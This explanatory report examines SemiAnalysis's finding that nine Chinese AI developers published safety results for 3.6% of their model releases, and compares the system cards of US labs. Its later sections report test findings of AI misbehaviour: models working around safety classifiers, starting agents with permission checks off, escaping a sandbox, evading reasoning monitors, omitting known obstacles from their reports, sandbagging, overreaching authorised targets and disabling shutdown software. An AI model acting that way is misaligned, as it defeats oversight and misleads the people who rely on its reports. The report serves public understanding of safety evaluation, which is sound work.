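# Safety disclosure by Chinese and US frontier AI labs after the October 2026 SemiAnalysis report

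## System cards, safety frameworks and the companies compared

On 8 October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that nine leading Chinese AI developers had published safety-test results for 31 of the 857 models they released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, or 3.6%. Results for nine of the 857 models, or 1.1%, were available at or before launch. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of Reuters' coverage, adds that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, though the companies could have tested privately.

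A release here means one model version that a company makes available to users or for download. SemiAnalysis counts every size and every dated snapshot separately, so one announcement can add several releases to the total. Alibaba's Qwen3 family, first released in April 2025, has eight language models, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). They range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's output), and those near the small end can run on a phone. Only the largest could plausibly be called a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons mostly concern frontier models.

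### Two kinds of document and two kinds of test

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report how it tested the model for safety and what it found. Some labs call it a model card. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what results would restrict or stop a release. It covers all of the company's models, including future ones.

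The tests behind these documents also come in two kinds. One is the behavioural safety test, in which the tester asks a model for harmful output and records what it does. Testers usually also try jailbreaks, which use wording or framing to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A good behavioural test also includes harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones but be useless. The Safety Index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 works this way. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), it combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

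A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause serious harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. If the model refuses to attack a practice network, evaluators don't learn whether it could have broken in. They therefore try to get the model to perform as well as it can, sometimes by using a version that the developer never trained to refuse.

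Suppose an invented company, Fernway, publishes a system card for an invented model, Larch. The card might report behavioural results, such as that Larch refused 96% of 2,000 harmful requests when testers asked plainly and 81% when they used jailbreaks, and that it wrongly refused 3% of harmless ones. It might also report dangerous-capability results, such as that Larch, working alone, broke into 4 of 20 computers on a practice network, and that volunteers planning a laboratory procedure did no better with Larch than with a search engine. Each of these findings is a model-matched result, the unit that SemiAnalysis counted, which means a published safety finding that a reader can tie to one named model. A line on Fernway's website promising that it tests all its models rigorously would not count.

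Fernway's safety framework might predate Larch by a year and never mention it. The framework would name cyberattacks and biological weapons as dangers Fernway tests for, and state in advance how Fernway will respond to certain results. For example, if a model breaks into more than half of the practice computers, Fernway will offer it only through its own monitored service. If a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, Fernway will not release it until its safeguards have withstood outside testing. Larch broke into 4 of the 20 practice computers, well below that first threshold. A reader would need the system card to learn Larch's score and the framework to learn what Fernway would have done about a score of 14.

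The LessWrong essay *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* describes a strategy in which governments could require every frontier company to publish a safety framework, test new models for dangerous capabilities, and take the framework's precautions if the tests find them. It also notes that the Chinese standards committee TC260 has named some of the same dangers that US companies test for, including help with engineering weapons of mass destruction and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself beyond its developer's control.

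Safety testing is also not very expensive for the richest labs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test other developers' models, at about $5 million and $15 million, and supposes that OpenAI might spend $25 million to replicate their work. The same post, written before GPT-6 existed, guessed that training the model would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the testing would cost at most a thousandth as much as the training. People at AI labs told the blog's author that complexity and personnel would be a larger burden than money. These are rough guesses, and they apply less well to Chinese start-ups. Meinhardt and colleagues describe DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as working under tighter limits on money and computing power, so $25 million would be a much larger share of their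 spending.

### Why publishing differs from testing, and both from safety

The 3.6% figure measures disclosure. It doesn't establish how many Chinese models went untested, let alone how many are unsafe. A lab can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, and a small translation model that nobody tested may be harmless. A lab can also publish excellent tests of a dangerous model. If Larch had broken into 14 of the 20 computers, and Fernway had published that result but released the model anyway, the release would have been reckless even though the disclosure was fine. For most of the Chinese releases, outsiders relying on the developer's publications cannot tell whether the model was tested or whether it is safe.

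Outside evaluators, which are government institutes, nonprofits or companies that test models they did not develop, sometimes find out what a developer has not disclosed. In October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and would follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The group's report gave the public information about the model but did not improve DeepSeek's own disclosure.

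Published results also need checking. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that many leading models performed differently in independent tests than in their developers' reports. Those tests measured general ability, but developers have at least as much reason to overstate their models' safety.

Even so, three groups have much to gain from disclosure. The largest is users, especially businesses and public agencies that build products on someone else's model. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly ahead of US developers at 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on a Chinese one. If the original developer has published no safety results, anyone building on the model has to test it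 themselves to get any, which most small firms will not do.

Regulators have a similar problem with higher stakes. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 drew wide attention for matching leading US models on autonomous tasks, just as leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that "industry-wide confusion over how to measure AI risk" was slowing preparations. If a developer hasn't published an evaluation, a government that wants to know whether a new foreign model could help someone attack a power grid has to run its own, usually after the model's release.

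Rival labs care about each other's safety disclosures because caution costs them money. A company deciding whether to hold back a model will want to know whether its competitors test for the same dangers and would stop at the same point. This is one reason disclosure comes up in the dispute over slowing AI development. Disclosure also lets labs copy each other's methods.

Labs have good reasons to withhold some details. Publishing their most effective jailbreaks, or the biology questions their models answered best, would help people who want to cause harm. But a refusal rate, or a statement that a model fell below a threshold, gives an attacker very little help.

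### The nine Chinese and seven US developers

Four of the nine Chinese companies are large technology firms with many other businesses: Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; ByteDance, the company behind TikTok; Tencent, which runs WeChat; and Baidu, the search company, which makes the Ernie models. The other five are start-ups built around AI models: DeepSeek, which came out of the hedge fund High-Flyer; Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models; Moonshot, which makes Kimi; MiniMax; and StepFun.

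Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* describes frequent release of model weights as the usual approach of the top Chinese labs. Baidu resisted this the longest, then released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the smaller developers concentrate on a single flagship, while Alibaba has the resources to maintain families of models in many sizes and for many uses. A count of releases will therefore count a company like Alibaba more heavily than one like DeepSeek, regardless of what either publishes about safety.

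The main US developers are Anthropic (Claude); OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it); Google DeepMind (Gemini); Meta; xAI, now SpaceXAI (Grok); Amazon; and Microsoft. They mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software send requests to the model. But Meta built its early reputation in AI on the downloadable Llama models, and OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025.

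### What open weights change about a safety test

Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download and run without the developer's service-side safeguards. A company that runs a model itself relies heavily on those safeguards. It can filter requests and answers, detect and ban suspicious accounts, and patch the model when somebody finds a new jailbreak. The downloaded file includes none of these protections. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* gives an example from political censorship. Chinese chatbots run behind keyword filters, which foreign researchers can avoid by testing the versions that the same companies upload to Hugging Face. A filter on questions about nerve agents could be avoided just as easily.

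Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, and a modest amount of training can remove most of its refusals. If the developer later discovers a problem, it cannot recall the model, because copies will continue to circulate.

A safety test of an open model has to cover more than a test of a closed one. The tester should examine the model without the company's filters and check whether further training can remove its refusals. If Fernway had put Larch's weights online, the 96% refusal rate would describe only the unmodified model, and the 4 computers out of 20 would be the more informative number. Even that might be too low, because a determined user could give Larch better tools or train it further on hacking. Dangerous-capability evaluations are therefore more important than behavioural tests for open models. Timing also matters, because a company that finds a problem a month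 after launch can restrict access to a closed model but cannot withdraw an open one that people have already downloaded. For that reason, the 1.1% of releases with results by launch is arguably more worrying than the 3.6%.

Open models have one advantage for safety testing because anyone with enough computing power can examine them without the developer's permission or cooperation. But outside evaluators can't start until the model is released to everyone.

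### SemiAnalysis

SemiAnalysis is best known for studying computer chips, so counting safety documents is a departure from its usual work. Dylan Patel started the firm alone in 2020 and remains its chief executive and chief analyst, according to AI Engineer's *SemiAnalysis*, a short profile from August 2026. Patel says in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that the firm has about 90 people, many of them engineers and many others formerly at hedge funds. Its products are forecasts and datasets on subjects such as chip shipments, networking equipment and the electricity supply of more than 5,000 data centres. The articles on SemiAnalysis' *Dylan Patel* page cover similar subjects, including memory chips, Huawei's chip production and xAI's largest data centre.

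Most people come across SemiAnalysis through its newsletter, which has over 250,000 subscribers, according to Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor*. Most subscribers read it for free, and a minority pay $500 a year. The company earns more from selling research and data, and it expected revenue above $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier. SemiAnalysis' *Core Research* describes the newsletter as the firm's "public layer" and the paid reports as a product for "subscribers putting capital to work". The firm also does advisory work, and its clients include AI companies, chipmakers, cloud providers and investors.

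SemiAnalysis has recently moved closer to investing itself. The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* calls Patel a hybrid of media, technology and investing. Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026) reports that an entity named SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I filed a notice with the US securities regulator in July 2026. In September, SemiAnalysis bought Citrini Research, whose gloomy report on AI and white-collar work had triggered a sell-off in software shares earlier in the year, according to Dong Jing's *SemiAnalysis Acquires Citrini* (2026), written for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

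SemiAnalysis also has strong opinions about China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), its December 2026 article on US export controls, said that an "Intelligence War" had begun and that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The firm also has customers with money at stake in the contest between US and Chinese AI. Its views and its customers' interests are reasons to check its count, which is unusually easy to do because a single overlooked system card would be enough to correct an entry.

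## How SemiAnalysis counted 857 Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis published its count in *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*. The title appears to be a reply to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has called on governments to slow the development of the most powerful models. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026) describes his proposal as a series of steps, from independent evaluators inside AI companies to regulation, then coordination among democracies, and finally global agreements that include China. SemiAnalysis is evidently sceptical about the last step. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, reports SemiAnalysis's conclusion that China's safety rules currently govern services already in operation more than they affect how fast companies develop and release frontier models. The count of safety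 results is part of the evidence for that conclusion.

### The sample and the search

The 857 releases, which run from 2021 to 15 September 2026, look like an attempt at a complete list of the nine developers' models rather than a random sample. If so, the 3.6% has no margin of sampling error, unlike an opinion poll result. It could still be wrong if SemiAnalysis left releases off the list, failed to find documents, or put documents in the wrong category.

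The count covers nine leading companies, not all Chinese AI developers. For example, Artificial Analysis' review of Chinese AI included Yi-Large in its model comparison, but the start-up that makes it, 01.AI, is not one of the nine. Smaller developers could have a better or worse record, and the 3.6% figure doesn't cover them.

SemiAnalysis must have searched at least press and investor accounts as well as system cards, because one of its categories is for models whose safety testing came up only in those accounts. The wider search matters because Chinese companies have no standard place to publish safety results. A developer could publish them in a technical report, on a download page, in a blog post or in a filing for a stock market listing, and could do so only in Chinese.

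### What qualified as a result

SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model as disclosure, according to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of Reuters' coverage. The results could concern harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity (insulting or hateful text), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

Calling a model "safety-trained" therefore did not qualify, because that claim includes no finding. A combined refusal rate for all of a company's models would not qualify either, because a reader could not tie it to a specific model.

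This rule is strict about the form of a disclosure but very lenient about its substance. If Fernway, the invented company from the previous section, had published only a single toxicity score for its model Larch, Larch would count as much as a model with a 200-page system card. So a release can be among the 31 with results without having a thorough safety report.

SemiAnalysis sorted the releases into four groups:

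| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| A published result for the named model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A safety claim without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| A mention only in press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Total | 857 | 100% |

The groups add up to 857, so each release falls into exactly one of them. The strictness of the rule makes very little difference to the result. If SemiAnalysis had accepted the ten vague claims as results, the rate would have been 4.8%. Including the three press and investor mentions as well would have raised it to 5.1%. Some readers may think the definition is unfair to Chinese companies, but even without it, about 19 releases in 20 had no result, claim or mention.

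### Results by developer

The breakdown by company combines the five start-ups:

| Developer | Releases | Releases with a result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 238 | 7 | 2.9% |
| Tencent | 133 | 1 | 0.8% |
| ByteDance | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
| Baidu | 49 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Five start-ups | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| All nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

These rows also add up to 857 releases and 31 results. (The start-ups' 6.3% and the overall 3.6% have the same digits in reverse, so they are easy to mix up.)

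The four large companies made 63% of the releases and published results for 11 of them, while the start-ups published results for 20. If money were the main obstacle, one would expect the start-ups to publish fewer results, since they have much less money. A start-up with a single flagship may put more work into the accompanying report, or start-ups may have more to gain from impressing foreign customers and researchers. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. It also combines the five start-ups, so one company could have published most of the 20 results.

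The overall rate is low even without Alibaba, which accounts for 28% of the releases, many of them small models. The other eight companies have 24 results for 619 releases, or 3.9%.

SemiAnalysis rightly warns against using its figures to rank developers, because a difference of a few results is almost no evidence of how seriously a company takes safety. Baidu has one result for 49 releases. If it had published a single document with separate results for four models instead of one, its rate would be 8.2%, higher than the start-ups' combined rate. Tencent could double its rate with one more result.

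### When the results appeared

Nine releases had results at or before launch. Antipov reports that another 16 got them later, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. After 349 days, most developers would have moved on to a newer model.

The nine and the 16 account for only 25 of the 31 releases, and Antipov does not explain the other six. Perhaps SemiAnalysis could not establish when their results first appeared, a common problem with web pages that companies edit without recording the date. Even if all six had results by launch, the main finding would change little, with the total rising from nine releases (1.1%) to 15 (1.8%).

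The 42-day median covers only the models that eventually got safety results, so it can give too favourable an impression. Leaving aside the six unexplained cases, 842 models were released without results, and only 16 of them, about one in 53, got results later.

The delays create a small bias against the newest models. Some of those released in August and September 2026 may have been about to get results when SemiAnalysis finished its work. But if one in 53 releases gets a late result, even 100 very recent releases would produce about two more results, which would raise the overall rate from 3.6% to 3.9%.

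### What the results covered

According to Antipov, 93% of the reasoning models in the count had no published results. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before answering, which helps with difficult tasks such as mathematics and programming. Antipov calls their missing results the most noticeable gap in the data, which is a little misleading, because about 7% of reasoning models did have results, nearly twice the rate for all releases. The gap is still worrying because these models tend to be the most capable and are the most likely to give real help to someone planning a cyberattack.

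The nine documents available at launch were also narrow. Only four described behavioural safety and only three covered capabilities relevant to cyberattacks or biological risks, so at least two covered neither. Those may have reported only on toxicity or privacy, which SemiAnalysis' definition allows. Antipov says Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of dangerous capabilities.

By launch, only three of the 857 releases, or 0.35%, had a published test of what the model could help someone do. This is arguably the most important finding in the count, because the case for worrying about frontier models rests mostly on that kind of help. ПРАЙМ reports that by October 2026, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with published tests covering all three of cyber risks, biological risks and loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' wishes and they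 cannot stop it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do publish such tests.

A release can also count as having a result while users still lack the information they need. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it looked for the developer's own figures on agent security and found none. CAISI's tests of agent security measured whether an attacker could hijack the model with instructions planted in an email, a calendar event or a document. A company that lets the model read its staff's email would especially want that information, which a toxicity score doesn't provide.

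### How the choice of unit changes the rate

The most serious objection to the 3.6% figure is that SemiAnalysis counted every model size and every dated snapshot (an updated version that keeps the model's name and adds a date) as a separate release. Developers often do their safety testing on one model in a family, usually the largest, and counting by release then treats all the others as failures. Other researchers separate models in a similar way to compare performance, which makes sense for that purpose. For example, Artificial Analysis listed the 72-billion-parameter and 110-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 separately, and it labelled DeepSeek's R1 with the date of its May 2025 update.

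Alibaba's Qwen3 family has eight language models. As a hypothetical example, suppose that Alibaba had published an excellent system card for the largest one at launch and nothing for the other seven. SemiAnalysis' method would count one release in eight as having a result, or 12.5%. If Alibaba then updated each model twice without publishing new results, there would be 24 releases and still one result, or 4.2%. Counting by family would give 100% in both cases.

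A company that carefully reported on the flagship of every new family could therefore have a rate of around 4%, close to the nine Chinese companies' 3.6%. It's impossible to tell from that rate alone whether a company reports this carefully or publishes almost nothing.

The method can also give a company too much credit. Suppose Alibaba had run one simple automatic toxicity test on all eight Qwen3 models and published the scores in a table. All eight would count, giving the family a rate of 100%, even though Alibaba would have learned nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons. SemiAnalysis found only seven results for Alibaba since 2021, so the company evidently did not publish even a table like that for most of its families.

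What would the overall rate be if one counted families? An exact answer would require sorting all 857 releases into families, but the arithmetic is simple enough to give a range. If the average family has *k* releases, there are 857/*k* families. If each family with any results has *m* of them on average, there are 31/*m* such families. The share of families with at least one result is therefore

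(31/*m*) ÷ (857/*k*) = 3.6% × *k*/*m*.

The rate rises as families get larger and falls as the results cluster in fewer families. The table below shows the rate for several family sizes, first with every result in a different family (*m* = 1) and then with two results in each family that has any (*m* = 2). The last column assumes that each of the nine launch results is in a different family, which gives the highest possible rate for disclosure at launch.

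| Releases per family | Number of families | Families with a result, *m* = 1 | Families with a result, *m* = 2 | Families with a result at launch, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SemiAnalysis' method) | 857 | 3.6% | not possible | 1.1% |
| 3 | 286 | 10.9% | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 171 | 18.1% | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 107 | 28.9% | 14.5% | 8.4% |
| 12 | 71 | 43.4% | 21.7% | 12.6% |

Model families probably average between three and eight releases. Qwen3 has eight sizes before any updates, but Alibaba is unusual, and start-ups focused on one flagship have much smaller families. With an average in that range, between 5% and 29% of families had at least one published result. For results published at launch, a reasonable upper estimate is about 8%, or slightly more if some of the six unexplained results also came out on time.

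Counting model families instead of individual releases could raise the share with published safety results from 3.6% to up to about 29%, assuming eight releases per family and the most favourable distribution of results. Both figures could be accurate, but they would leave readers with quite different impressions. Even under those assumptions, 71% of families had no published result of any kind, and more than 90% had none at launch.

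Counting by family can also reverse the order of the developers. By release, the start-ups lead Alibaba by 6.3% to 2.9%. If Alibaba's families averaged eight releases and the start-ups' averaged three, and every result belonged to a different family, Alibaba would have results for seven of about 30 families (24%) and the start-ups for 20 of about 106 (19%). But if Alibaba's seven results all came from one document about one family, its rate would fall to 3%. Nobody can determine the order by family without knowing how many families each developer's results cover.

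### Which unit is better?

Whether SemiAnalysis' method is suitable depends on what the reader wants to know. It is about right for a small business that runs an 8-billion-parameter model on its own computers and needs safety results for that model. The flagship's refusal rate would be a poor guide, because smaller models can refuse less reliably than larger models in the same family, and an update can weaken a safeguard that worked in the previous version.

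Flagship models matter much more than smaller ones for the risk of catastrophic misuse. If the largest model in a family can't help a novice make a biological weapon, a model a hundredth of its size almost certainly can't either, provided that the company trained both in roughly the same way. One good dangerous-capability evaluation of the largest model can then cover the whole family, and it is unreasonable to penalize a company for not repeating it on a model small enough to run on a phone.

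For this second reader, the best denominator would be frontier models alone. No such count exists, but one can again set limits. Suppose one release in ten, or about 86, was a frontier model when it came out. If all 31 results belonged to those models, 36% of them would have a result, and at most nine, or 10%, would have had one at launch. The real figures are probably lower, since at least some of the 31 results likely belong to non-frontier models.

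This reader may do better to ignore the percentages and look at two findings that hold whether one counts releases, families or flagships. No Chinese frontier model came with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Only three launch documents covered cyber or biological capabilities, which is very few for nine leading companies over more than five years.

The choice of unit also affects the comparison with the United States. American labs release small models and dated snapshots too, some without their own system cards. Under SemiAnalysis' rule, US labs would probably score lower than their reputation suggests, so it would be a mistake to compare the Chinese 3.6% with an assumed American 100%.

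### Early models, private tests and missed documents

The count starts in 2021, before ChatGPT, when publishing safety results with a language model was not yet common practice anywhere. There is a fair case for excluding such early models when judging a company's record today, but doing so probably would not change the rate much. If 200 of the 857 releases came out before 2024 and none of them had safety results, the rate since then would be 31 of 657, or 4.7%, compared with 3.6% for the full count. The rate would double to 7.2% only if half of all the releases came out before 2024. That seems unlikely, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun did not exist until 2023 and all nine companies have released more models as the industry has grown.

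The reasoning models provide a rough check on this because nearly all of them are recent. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, one of the first from China, came out in November 2024. Of the reasoning models, 93% still had no results, so the rate for recent models is probably closer to 7% than to 3.6%, which is still very low.

A more important qualification is that companies probably tested many of the 813 releases privately, even though SemiAnalysis found nothing for them. Some companies must have shown results to the authorities. Carr points out that China already has an extensive system of AI assessment, filing and government oversight. But SemiAnalysis found, according to ПРАЙМ, that Beijing's binding rules deal mainly with applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities. Private tests done to satisfy those rules probably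 concern what a chatbot says to the public, and are less likely to show whether a model can break into a computer network.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that normally studies computer chips, may also have missed some documents, especially in Chinese. Even people who follow Chinese AI closely miss some. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, corrects the newsletter's earlier claim that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, was testing a narrower range of dangers than before. The earlier claim overlooked safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai that CAICT had published in July 2025.

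It is unclear whether those evaluations should count, because the institute did the testing and the developers did not publish the results. ChinAI also notes that most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous, and SemiAnalysis required a named model. If all 15 qualified and none was already among the 31, the total would rise to 46 of the 857 releases, or 5.4%.

Missed documents can only make the reported rate too low, so the true rate is probably somewhat above 3.6%. Each additional release found to have results would add about 0.12 percentage points. Reaching 10% would take another 55 such releases, which would mean that SemiAnalysis had missed nearly two thirds of the releases with published results. Missed documents would have a larger relative effect on the rate for results at launch, because it rests on only nine releases. Finding another nine would double it to 2.1%.

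## What US labs publish with a model

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, and nobody appears to have applied its rule to US releases, so there is no comparable US figure for the 3.6%. Calculating one would require listing every model size and dated snapshot that US companies have released since 2021, then searching for a result for each. Applying the rule only to flagships, the strongest models each company offers at a given time, is much easier. But it makes US companies look better, because flagships are the models they are most likely to write system cards for.

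### Flagships under SemiAnalysis' rule

The table below covers a sample of eight flagship launches by six US companies, so it does not give a disclosure rate for all US releases. The Anthropic and OpenAI launches are from autumn 2026. The others are from 2025, so they are a weaker guide to what those companies do now.

| Company and model | Launch | Result for the named model? | When it appeared | What it covered |
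|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Early September 2026 | Yes | Card dated 1 September | Behaviour and dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Yes | Within two days | Behaviour and dangerous capabilities |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Yes | Same day | Behaviour and dangerous capabilities |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | Yes | Same day | Behaviour and dangerous capabilities |
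| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Yes | At launch | Behaviour and dangerous capabilities |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Yes | Same day | Behaviour and dangerous capabilities |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 30 April 2025 | Yes | Detailed results in July | Dangerous capabilities |
| Meta, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 5 April 2025 | Arguably | At launch | Refusals on political topics; conclusions without scores on weapons and cyberattacks |

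OpenAI published system cards for GPT-6 Astra and its next version on the days the models launched. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same date. OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations that day and to everyone else over the following days, so most customers could read the card before they could use the model. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that the next version launched on 17 November, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day.

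Anthropic's record looks similar. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the tests as "pre-deployment evaluations". The company announced the next pair of models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By 11 November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most of these documents, had written about the new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

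Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so SemiAnalysis would have to decide whether its counting rule should treat them as one release or two.

A company can satisfy the rule without a system card. OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, does so by including the model's 100% score on ExploitBench in a list of achievements that also covers mathematics and computer use. Anthropic uses ExploitBench in its own card as a test of cyber capability, so OpenAI's score is a dangerous-capability result as well as an advertisement. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 might also count, because it gives a refusal rate for a named model. Meta said the model refused to engage with contested political and social topics less than 2% of the time, down from 7% for its predecessor, and offered this as evidence that the model was less preachy.

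### What one card contains

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. About 125 of them are on safety, another 40 on general capabilities such as programming, and 27 on the model's welfare. Nearly every finding depends on which version of the model Anthropic tested. Fable 5.1 is the public version, with extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. A third, "helpful-only" version has no safeguards, and only Anthropic and its testers have access to it.

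Anthropic tested Mythos rather than Fable for catastrophic risks, because testing Fable would have partly measured its safeguards. For biology and chemistry, it used human-run and automated evaluations and compared the results with two levels of danger. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. The tests for CB-2 included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered versions of a virus's outer shell would still package its genetic material. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It therefore released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable.

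The card's calm language understates how alarming that conclusion is. Anthropic was selling a model that, without its safeguards, could help someone with modest training make a chemical or biological weapon. Preventing this depends on the safeguards and on keeping the unprotected version away from people who would misuse it.

Scores on the cyber tests were higher still. Mythos 5.1 beat Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, on almost all of them, and Anthropic called the new pair its strongest models so far at cyber tasks. It therefore set Fable's classifiers, the programs that detect and stop dangerous exchanges, to block more than strictly necessary, accepting that they would also block some harmless work. But it let all Fable users search source code for vulnerabilities, which defenders need to do constantly and attackers also do. Anthropic had found no jailbreak of Fable that it rated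 as critical.

Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it rarely refused harmless ones. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai, its consumer website, improved the results when the company repeated the tests there. A business that uses the model through the API and writes its own instructions would not get that improvement automatically.

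The card also covers agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Mythos 5.1 resisted hidden malicious instructions better than any earlier Claude model on one outside benchmark. In another test, the helpful-only version planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign, and it scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and because models now score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The first reason is fair, but near-maximum scores on a manipulation test are, if anything, a reason for more concern. It matters more that Anthropic, which sells the model, decided what the score meant.

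The longest part of the card, at 49 pages, covers alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developer and users want when nobody is trying to misuse it. Anthropic monitored the model's work inside the company before release and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Mythos 5.1 did things such as working around a safety classifier, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had authorised, or starting helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aims of its own. At a rate just under 0.01%, ten million completions could include almost 1,000 such cases.

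An outside tester also saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. It raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from very low to low, mainly because of incidents in earlier cybersecurity evaluations, and released the model.

Hardly any of this makes Anthropic look good, which counts in the card's favour. A company that only wanted to advertise its new model would have left out the sandbox incident and the statement that the model was "less honest under pressure" than its recent ones.

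### How far to trust the results

Anthropic ran most of these evaluations itself, although outside testers contributed some. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in releasing the models they test, but they do report unfavorable results. The most striking example is OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's main findings. Both models met OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released both models with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

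The card also reports several ways the models had become worse. In some tests, Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both models were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. They had also become less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting the self-improvement rating "rather than dodging", but doubts the extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

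GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, which affects how to read the other findings. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use, so a better score could mean that the model is safer or only that it is better at recognising tests. In dangerous-capability evaluations, a model might instead do badly on purpose to seem harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz raises this worry about GPT-6.2's biology scores, some of which fell slightly, though he says it comes more from a general concern about sandbagging than from the scores themselves.

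Readers also need to know whether the tester left the safeguards on. In the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that when given a difficult or impossible task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it was authorised to attack 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI specifies that Sol ran without production safeguards, but its wording leaves unclear whether Astra did too. If Astra had them, the safeguards may account for part of the improvement.

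The meaning of 0% also depends on the number of attempts. Zero failures in 100 attempts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. That difference is large for a model that carries out millions of tasks.

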